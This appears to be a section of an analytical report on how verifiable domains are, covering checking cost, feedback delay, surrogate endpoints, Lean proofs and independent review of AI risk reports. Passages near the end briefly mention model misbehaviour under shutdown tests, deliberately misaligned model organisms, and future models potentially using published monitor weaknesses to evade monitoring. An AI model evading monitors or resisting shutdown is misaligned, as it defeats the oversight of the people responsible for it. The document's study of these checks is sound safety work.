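Easy checks also help a producer during the work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much difference this makes to software projects. He uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's own tasks at about five hours.

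Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas. He had expected a factor of about 4, and thought well over 100 was plausible. He put the horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years for the best public models in March 2026. He thought it was much shorter at 90% reliability.

His explanation is that an AI can write a set of tests and then keep improving its program until the tests pass, so a mistake along the way rarely ruins the project. Easy checks also help companies train the models, but he thinks the larger advantage comes from checks the AI can run itself. He expects the gap between tasks an AI can check itself and tasks only its developer can check to be bigger than the gap between tasks only its developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

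An easy check doesn't help much if none of the candidate outputs is good. Greenblatt tried two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas.

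A reader objected that these software tasks are also unusually easy to split up. A large team of people who barely knew the project could do much of the work if each picked a failing test, fixed it and made sure nothing else broke. If so, the AI may only need to work well for a few days at a time, and the ease of checking explains less of the result. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that AI limited to short pieces of work could still speed up research a lot. Separating the two explanations would require large projects that are easy to check but hard to split up.

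Later evidence supports the claim that AI can do very large projects of this kind, but doesn't explain why. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI and METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes its finding that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark.

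In MirrorCode, unlike GDPval, nearly all the effort goes into producing the output. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the original program supplies the correct outputs. These tests also let the AI work on one mismatch at a time, so the benchmark has the same feature the reader objected to. The models may have seen some of the original code in training, though they also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorized.

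### Is cost only the price of soundness?

The effort a check takes and its soundness are worth grading separately, even though more effort often makes a check sounder. The table compares how much soundness extra effort adds when checking a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix product and when checking the professional work in GDPval.

| Check | Cost, as a share of production cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, 1 round of Freivalds's test | 0.3% | 50% |
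| Matrix product, 10 rounds | 3% | 0.1% |
| Matrix product, 20 rounds | 6% | 0.0001% |
| Professional work, automated grader | Very low | 25% |
| Professional work, one expert | 24% | 18% |
| Professional work, three experts voting | 71% | 8% |

For the matrix, costs are relative to ordinary multiplication, and errors are the highest probability that a wrong product passes. For professional work, errors are wrong verdicts on which of two deliverables is better. These are rough estimates from GDPval, in which experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time.

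That assumption is generous, because if the experts share some mistakes, each is wrong more than 18% of the time, and extra votes can't remove the shared mistakes.

Cost is therefore a dimension of verifiability, but a cost figure means little without the error rate achieved at that cost. A user who can tolerate 1% errors can check a matrix product for about 2% of the cost of computing it, but may be unable to get that reliability for professional work however much they spend. How the two domains rank can also depend on the budget. One round of the matrix test has a higher error rate than the automated grader, while ten rounds have a far lower one. Some of the money spent on checking also goes to things other than a lower error rate, such as tests that cover more of what the user wants.

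How much to spend on a check depends on what an error would cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for errors that pass from one AI agent to the next. A more expensive check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the product of the loss from an error, the probability that there is one, and the increase in the chance of catching it. Suppose 10% of outputs contain an error, and an $86 review raises the chance of catching it by 40 percentage points. The review is worthwhile if a missed error costs at least $2,150.

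If the producer improves until only 1% of outputs contain an error, the threshold rises to $21,500. Better producers therefore make careful checking harder to justify, except where mistakes are very expensive. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), even a small improvement in the AI can make a worker stop checking its output altogether.

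## Feedback delay as separate from cost

Feedback delay is the time between an output and a trustworthy verdict on it. Expensive checks are often slow, but a check can easily be one without the other.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that a certain party will be in government ten years from now. Scoring the forecast will cost almost nothing, but nobody can do it until then. A company that doubts a set of accounts can get an answer within a week, but paying 50 specialists $150 an hour to review them for 40 hours each would cost $300,000. Rerunning a large computation on 10,000 rented processors for three days would cost $1.44 million at $2 per processor-hour.

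Part of any feedback delay is the wait for the evidence to exist, and the rest is the time it takes to examine it. Money mostly shortens the examination. More auditors may cut an audit from a month to a week, but an outcome that occurs in 2036 can't be observed earlier, whatever the budget.

Enrolling more patients in a clinical trial can shorten some waits but not others. If a cancer trial needs about 200 deaths before anyone can compare two treatments, and 10% of patients die each year, it will take about two years with 1,000 patients and one year with 2,000. But the larger trial can't show who is alive after five years until five years have passed.

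### Rounds of correction

A forecaster who makes 1,000 forecasts about 2036 will get 1,000 verdicts, which are far better evidence of skill than one. But the verdicts all arrive together, so the forecaster can't use any of them to improve the other forecasts. Learning from mistakes takes repeated rounds of making an attempt, getting a verdict and trying again. The table shows how many complete rounds fit into ten years.

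| Delay | If a new attempt takes no time | If each attempt takes a week |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 5.3 million | 521 |
| One month | 120 | 97 |
| Three years | 3 | 3 |

Speeding up a check that is already much faster than the work saves little time, but when feedback takes three years, speeding up the work makes little difference because most of the time is spent waiting.

Parallel attempts can partly make up for having fewer rounds of feedback. Someone can find a hidden number between 1 and a million by asking whether it is above chosen values. If they hear each answer before asking the next question, they need 20 questions. If they get only three rounds, they can ask 99 questions per round, narrowing the range a hundredfold each time, for a total of 297. With a single round, they need 999,999. So three rounds may be enough for someone with plenty of money who can list all the options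 in advance. In research, though, the results of one experiment often suggest the next, so the two can't be run in parallel.

### What delay does to learning

A long delay makes it harder to tell which decision caused a result. If a shop changes one thing a week for three years and then finds its profits have fallen, it has about 156 possible causes and one result. Even if each change had a simple, separate effect, the owner would need at least 156 different measurements to work out every effect. A controlled experiment avoids much of this problem. A cancer trial that assigns treatments at random can show after five years which treatment worked better, because everything else that happened in those years affected both groups about equally.

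Errors also spread while people wait. An adviser who makes one recommendation every working day will make about 20 before finding out whether the first was right if feedback takes a month, and about 750 if it takes three years. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may all need correcting. In research, other people also build on the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI systems that design their own measures of progress, because a flaw in a measure affects all later research that optimizes for that measure.

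Conditions change during a long wait for feedback, so a verdict that is correct about the past may no longer hold. After three years, a city may know that its road charge cut traffic when most people commuted five days a week, but not whether it still does.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced a distinction in 2001 between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is an early 20th-century doctor in a New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before clear symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and his predictions always came true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease between patients.

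Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make this more exact by comparing the situation in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their running example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants, and several things can go wrong:

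- The company hires only high scorers, so the manager never finds out how low scorers would have done.
- The local university lowers its admission standards, and the best candidates stop applying without the manager noticing.
- The people hired for their high scores get excellent mentors, so they do well whether or not the test means anything.
- The manager judges by something unrelated to performance, such as appearance.

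More data won't fix any of these. Hogarth and colleagues note that predictions in a kind environment can be worse than in some wicked ones if there is enough random noise.

Delay isn't part of this definition. The typhoid doctor didn't have to wait years for his results, yet he learned the wrong lesson from them. People can learn the seasons well from experience, even though they take a year to repeat. But delay makes some of the mismatches more likely, because applicants, markets and cities have more time to change before the results come in.

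Quick feedback can also mislead by arriving before the effects that matter. Hogarth and colleagues describe managers who drop a new process because its first effects are bad, and so never see whether it would have improved results later.

One remedy is to build a kind environment artificially. In experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulated random process play out many times, and those people then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong. Simulation shortens the wait for feedback from years to minutes, but only where someone already knows enough about the process to simulate it.

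### When experts can stand in for a slow verdict

If the real verdict is years away, an obvious alternative is to ask an expert now. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

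Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition, but they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied its successes, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse.

A 1992 review by James Shanteau sorted professions by how well experienced people performed. It found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

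Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of the job and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that this is normal and that people are often overconfident when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't. A financial analyst may get ample feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

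The lists don't isolate the effect of delay, since these professions also differ in how predictable their subject is. The same problem affects the best-known study of long-range forecasting, by Philip Tetlock. After fifteen years, his experts turned out to have predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. If they are right, even instant feedback would not have helped the experts much.

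Slow feedback can postpone the verdict on an output and also leave the experts who might give an early opinion with little chance to learn from past verdicts. Kahneman and Klein found that experts' confidence is an unreliable guide to their accuracy, so it doesn't help identify those who judge well despite the lack of feedback.

### Early signs of a late outcome

People can also measure a proxy, which is something that happens sooner and tends to occur with the outcome they want. They get feedback faster, but on a narrower property.

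Cancer researchers have studied this trade-off in detail. The outcome that matters most is usually overall survival, or how long patients live after joining a trial. Because this can take years to measure, researchers often use surrogate endpoints, such as whether tumours shrink (response) or how long patients go before the cancer gets worse (progression-free survival). Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, point out that surrogates don't themselves benefit patients, and that their link to outcomes that matter to patients is often weak or unknown. Yet most new cancer drugs in the United States were approved based on surrogate measures, according to a research team quoted in Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015).

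A surrogate can predict which patients will live longer without predicting which treatments will lengthen lives. Patients whose cancer returns late usually live longer than those whose cancer returns early. But a drug that delays the cancer's return may not help patients live longer, since its side effects might kill as many people as the delay saves. To test whether a surrogate predicts a treatment's effect on survival, researchers have to check across trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most.

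*Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* pooled data on 15,071 lung cancer patients from 60 trials. One of its surrogates was disease-free survival, the time until a patient relapses or dies. In trials that gave chemotherapy alongside surgery, without radiotherapy, its squared correlation with overall survival across individual patients was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation is strong, but partly by definition, because a patient who dies without relapsing has the same survival time on both measures.

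*Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) compared 15 breast cancer trials. PFS2 is roughly the time until the cancer gets worse a second time, after a further treatment. A treatment's effect on PFS2 had a correlation of 0.71 with its effect on survival, so it explained about half of the variation in survival effects.

This overstates how useful PFS2 is as an early signal, because some of the PFS2 figures came from later follow-up. When the researchers used only the first PFS2 result each trial reported, they found a correlation of 0.55 across nine trials, which explains about 30% of the variation. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.90, so the early figure might predict survival very well or not at all.

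Surrogates also tend to predict near outcomes better than distant ones. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies across 20 types of cancer. Tumour response appeared to have a weaker and more variable link to overall survival than to progression-free survival, which comes earlier.

### Combining several early signs

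One early sign may miss much of what a treatment does, so it can help to use several. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a method for this called the surrogate index. It needs an older set of data, on people whose late outcome is already known, and a new experiment in which only the early signs are available:

1. In the older data, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early signs.
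2. In the new experiment, use the formula to calculate a predicted outcome for each person. This prediction is the index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group. The difference is the estimated late effect.

For example, a researcher wants to know how a job training scheme will affect annual earnings in ten years' time. In the older data, the best formula for predicting tenth-year earnings is $10,000, plus $8,000 times the share of the first two years that a person spent in work, plus half the person's second-year earnings. In the new experiment, training raises the average share of time in work from 60% to 70% and average second-year earnings from $16,000 to $17,000. The researcher can therefore estimate, eight years early, that training will raise earnings by $800 + $500, or $1,300 a year.

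The estimate depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the training affects later earnings only through the early signs in the formula. If it also gives people a qualification that raises their earnings only from year five, the estimate will be too low. The second is that the early signs predict later earnings in the new group as they did in the old one, which is the match that Hogarth and colleagues require of a kind environment. Adding more early signs helps with the first assumption but not much with the second.

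Nobody can fully test either assumption for a new treatment until the late outcome is known. Researchers can test a surrogate only on treatments old enough to have survival results, so it may not predict survival for a drug that works in a new way, which is the case where people most want to rely on it.

### Late verdicts and irreversible errors

A delay matters more when the mistake is hard to undo. A city that learns after three years that its road charge was a bad idea can stop charging drivers and possibly refund them. If it had demolished a neighbourhood to build a road, learning after three years that this was a mistake would be much less useful.

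Fast feedback doesn't help if the damage is already permanent. For example, a doctor may learn within the hour that the dose they gave a patient was fatal.

A long delay in feedback is sometimes fairly harmless. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed must carry light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The mistake wasted years of research effort, but they could drop it as soon as they knew better.

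Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, lacks "the safe feedback loops" that let other fields correct themselves. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI systems helps assess whether the next is safe, and people might discover a mistaken assessment only after deployment.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. The trade-off is mainly about irreversibility rather than delay. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person. A company training an AI to make money can move along this range in steps, starting with simulated trades, then making real ones, and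 finally rewarding the AI for raising the value of a whole business. The risks grow at each step, but the company can usually survive a failure and try again.

For alignment, the most direct test would be to build an AI far more capable than people and see what it does. The result might come quickly, but there might be no second attempt. Safer tests are less direct. According to the note, the easiest one, asking human reviewers whether the research looks good, calls for particular caution.

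### How much feedback alignment research gets

Other researchers think this picture leaves out much ordinary experimental feedback. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists several areas where progress is already measurable. In automated auditing, for example, one AI system puts another in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A third system judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. Anthropic's models improved on it with each of two further releases in the six months after May 2025. A few simple changes to training also cut one kind of misbehaviour to about zero.

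Paul Christiano made an older version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. He concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

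Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety work because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and recover, since AI has improved smoothly and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic points to "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can test remedies on them, much like infecting fruit flies instead of people.

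Both sides are partly right because they are grading different outputs. A new training method meant to stop today's models from cheating gets quick feedback, and a failure does little harm. Neither is true of an assessment that a system more capable than its assessors is safe. Carlsmith divides the field similarly, and hopes that AI systems can do much of the research that experiments or formal methods can check, then use the results to help with the rest.

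Researchers disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker models will carry over to stronger ones. In Hogarth's terms, they are learning in one setting and will have to act in another. Leike accepts that current work is on "easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce, and Hubinger agrees that nobody has yet tested these methods on systems smarter than people. Training on human approval can also hide the mismatch between the two settings. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth compares such training to paying programmers for having fewer error messages.

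If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the mismatch at each step is smaller, and developers can correct their methods between releases. The three Anthropic releases that Leike compares came out about three months apart on average, which would allow around 40 rounds of correction in a decade. But Leike also warns that AI may soon speed up AI research. If ten years of capability growth then happened in one, and releases still came every three months, there would be only four rounds, each following a much larger increase in capability.

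## Who can run the check: expertise, access and trust

Someone who wants to check a company's claim that its AI models are safe faces another obstacle besides slow feedback: the company holds most of the evidence. A check can be sound, cheap and fast and still be useless to a person who can't run it and has no reason to trust those who can. So it helps to ask three things about any check:

- Who has the skill? Few people can tell whether a page of advanced number theory is right.
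- Who has the data or equipment? Any competent statistician could re-analyse a psychologist's experiment, but only if the psychologist shares the raw data.
- Whose verdict can other people rely on? An auditor may have both the skill and the company's books, but shareholders learn little from the audit if the company can replace any auditor who finds problems.

### Public and designated verification

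A check is publicly verifiable if anyone can run it without special access, secret information or trust in the producer. Freivalds's test for matrix products qualifies once the three matrices are published, because each reader can generate their own random vector of zeros and ones. A reader who relies on someone else's run has to trust that person, who may have chosen a vector that makes a wrong product pass.

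Cryptographers build checks of both kinds on purpose. With a digital signature, the sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. With a message authentication code, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. If the tags match, the receiver knows the message came from the sender, since nobody else has the key. But the receiver can't prove this to a judge, because the receiver could have computed the same tag.

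Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo extended the idea to proofs in 1996. Suppose Alice wants to convince only Bob of a claim. She proves the statement "either the claim is true or I know Bob's secret key", using a method that hides which half is true. Bob knows he has kept his key secret, so he concludes that the claim is true. If he shows the proof to Carol, she can't tell whether the claim is true, because Bob knows his key and could have made the proof even if the claim were false.

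The interactive proofs described earlier have a similar limit. In the protocol for showing that two graphs differ, a transcript of correct answers convinces the verifier but not an onlooker. The onlooker can't rule out that the prover knew beforehand which graph the verifier would pick in each round.

For protocols in which the verifier only sends random coin tosses, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way in 1986 to let anyone check the proof later. The prover computes the "coin tosses" by feeding the messages so far into a fixed scrambling function, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But a dishonest prover can retry in private until a false claim passes, so designers make the chance of error extremely small, often around 2⁻¹²⁸.

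### Judging a product before purchase, after use or never

Economists have studied a similar problem from the buyer's side. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished qualities buyers can judge before they pay, such as the style of a dress (search qualities), from those they can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna (experience qualities). Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. One of its examples is having an appendix removed, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

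A single product can have all three kinds of quality. A driver can see a car's colour in the showroom and learn its fuel consumption on the road, but may never find out whether the garage needed to replace the brakes. Another mechanic could have told at a glance, so the category depends on the buyer as well as the product.

Using an output can itself be a way to check it. A customer who can't read code can run a software patch for a month and see whether it crashes, though this won't reveal a security hole that nobody has attacked yet. Much medical advice is hard to check through use. If a doctor tells a patient with failing kidneys to avoid a painkiller and the patient stays well, neither of them learns whether the drug would have done any harm.

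The categories also help predict when a seller's reputation can replace a check. Suppose a garage makes an extra $30 by cheating a customer, and loses $100 in future profit if the customer finds out. If every customer finds out, the garage loses $70 each time it cheats. If only one in five does, it gains $10 on average. Fear of losing customers keeps this garage honest only if at least 30% of the customers it cheats find out, which is unlikely for a credence quality.

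### What a court can establish

Economists who study contracts use "verifiable" in a narrower sense. Information is observable if the parties to a contract know it, and verifiable if a court could establish it well enough to enforce the contract. The Overcoming Bias blog post *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that people can insure against rain but not against feeling discouraged.

Discouragement is hard for anyone else to observe. More surprisingly, two parties can both know the truth and still be unable to write an enforceable contract about it. Suppose a publisher commissions a translation of a comic novel. Both the publisher and the translator can tell whether the result is funny, but if it is dull, the translator could deny it, and a judge would have little evidence for deciding who is right.

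This can prevent worthwhile work. Say an extra month's effort would cost the translator $4,000 and make the book worth $6,000 more to the publisher. An enforceable promise of $5,000 for a funny translation would leave each of them $1,000 better off. Without one, they have to bargain once the work is done. If they would then split the $6,000 equally, the translator would get $3,000 for work that cost $4,000, and so won't do it. In the 1980s Oliver Hart and other economists built a theory of incomplete contracts around problems like this.

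A grade therefore has to specify whether the verdict only guides the person who runs the check or must also bind someone else. The maintainers of a software project can easily see that a patch is sloppy. But a company paying a freelancer for patches may prefer to pay for passing tests, because both sides can show an outsider whether the tests passed. This helps explain why people often tie rewards to checks with poor coverage.

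The Overcoming Bias post goes further and suggests that verifiability is a social construct. On this view, people treat a fact as verifiable when they can ask many sources and all of them confidently give the same answer. But the post also points out that a totalitarian regime can make everybody agree that it is fair and that its fairness is a verifiable fact. So agreement is weak evidence unless people could have checked for themselves and safely reported a different answer. Public verifiability makes it possible for people to check, but can't guarantee that they can safely report what they find.

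### A proof that nobody can survey

In mathematics, the evidence is usually written out in the proof, so skill and trust matter more than access. Even so, who can check a proof varies greatly.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any counterexample must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that none of these could appear in a smallest counterexample.

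The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof had always been something a mathematician could survey, meaning check from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color proof. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, so brilliant and reliable that his colleagues start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that the computer's reliability gave good reason to believe the theorem, but that the theorem was therefore a new kind of mathematical knowledge, resting partly on something like an experiment.

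Some critics replied that long human proofs also depend on fallible memory and on trust in colleagues. The philosopher Paul Teller argued that surveyability affects how people check a proof, not whether it is a proof. Teller seems right, but Tymoczko's point still holds for checking, so a valid proof can get a low grade for who can check it.

A program also differs from Simon in that other people can inspect it and write another to compare. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal version of the proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Nobody can survey all of this version's steps either, but readers can now trust Coq's small, general kernel, which many other people use and test, instead of a program written specially for maps.

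### The dispute over abc

The abc conjecture is about sums of whole numbers, a + b = c, where a and b share no prime factors. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture implies that such cases are rare. More exactly, if we raise the product to any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the result for only finitely many such sums.

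Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, in four papers totaling about 500 pages and full of new concepts. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in 2018 and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that small changes couldn't fix. Mochizuki replied that they had wrongly treated certain objects as identical when his theory keeps them distinct. A journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in handling them.

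Anyone could download Mochizuki's papers, but understanding them took months or years, and many of the people who said they had understood them had worked closely with him. A mathematician who gives up after a month because the argument looks wrong can be dismissed as someone who never learned the theory, while those who find it promising keep going and become the experts. When a theory takes this long to learn, its experts may be a biased sample.

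Outsiders could only decide whom to trust about Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture takes only a few lines to state, so if Lean accepted a formal proof of it, readers could believe the result without understanding his theory. A failed attempt to formalize the papers would settle much less, since his supporters could blame the translation into Lean.

### The Yang–Mills committee

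In 2026 OpenAI approached five experts with a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. It still took specialists to establish what the proof showed. The experts' report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, but that it is harder to tell whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced.

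The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. A layperson who had run Lean on the original file would have received a correct verdict, but on a weaker result than the one OpenAI announced. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on, and Lean can't check attribution either.

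During the review, the committee kept the material to itself, so outsiders couldn't run even the part of the check that required no expertise. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with standard ones and hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. According to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, mathematicians were pressing them to publish, and 1,147 pages of other material would be released even later.

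The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then receive the material with an account of what it establishes. But it accepts that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed and with the known problems listed. This seems better than withholding the material, since readers are warned and can examine the files themselves.

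### What a layperson can check with Lean

Someone who knows no number theory can use Lean to confirm a lot about a proof. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package directory, takes one file containing the theorem as stated and another containing the claimed proof. The user lists the theorems to check and the axioms, or basic assumptions, that the proof may use. The tool tests whether the second file proves the stated theorems using only those axioms. It can also run a second, separately written kernel, so that a bad proof would have to pass both. This helps because Lean itself has had a soundness bug.

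The user may need a more powerful machine than a laptop, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how Anthropic asked the post's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The author first isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files, and then ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This worked, but the producer of the proof had supplied the equipment for checking it. A checker who wanted more independence from the producer could rent a similar machine elsewhere.

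Experts still have to judge whether the formal statement is the right one, which can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups, and thought the strongest evidence that the definitions were correct was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

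Even specialists often rely on other people's checks. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a result in quantum information in 2016, and the stronger version remained one of his favourite open problems. When OpenAI proved it, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he hadn't had time to read the proof but presumed it was correct, and he mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

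Most people will know about the Riemann hypothesis indirectly too. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the proof after computer checks. A reader who believes them is trusting strangers, much as in the abc dispute, but has more protection because the check is public. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of rerunning it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Anyone who finds a problem can show others how to reproduce it, without first persuading them to spend years learning a theory.

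### Evidence that only the company holds

Access matters much more when the producer has reasons, good or bad, to keep evidence private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The public version leaves out some of the internal version's material.

METR, the group that had maintainers review AI-written patches, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) to conclude, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally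 skilled reader with access only to the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Anthropic withheld details of certain weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models, which could use them to avoid the monitors. Public verifiability can therefore conflict with resistance to an optimizing producer. Random checks, like those on the conference schedule, avoid this conflict because the organizer can publish the method and keep only the random choices secret. The conflict is much harder to avoid when the weakness is a kind of activity that nobody monitors.

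Readers of the review also have to trust METR, whose independence was limited because Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but a veto also means the public might never see the least favourable reviews.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by disclosing how much their conclusions depend on secret material. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, that redacted information wasn't important to its conclusions except where noted. This told readers roughly how much the missing information mattered, even though they couldn't see it.

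METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's report, on AI's role in speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public and private versions of this section also differed in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the public version would be more confident than Anthropic was that AI had not yet reached the threshold of two.

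A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), reports that from mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies (which METR discloses) and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

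Giving up the veto addresses part of this criticism, but it gives METR no legal power, and Anthropic could still withdraw the access. More access improves the reviewers' verdict, but it does less to reassure a reader who doubts their independence.

### Does this describe the domain or the audience?

One could object that skill and access describe the user rather than the domain, so a domain's grade should cover only the work itself. A proof doesn't change when a mathematician learns to read it, and a risk report's conclusions don't become truer when the company publishes its evidence.

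The main reply is that every grade already presupposes a checker, such as a marker with an answer key. Without a specified checker, there would be nothing to measure, because a checker that knew everything could check any output instantly. Naming the checker only makes explicit an assumption that the other dimensions also need.

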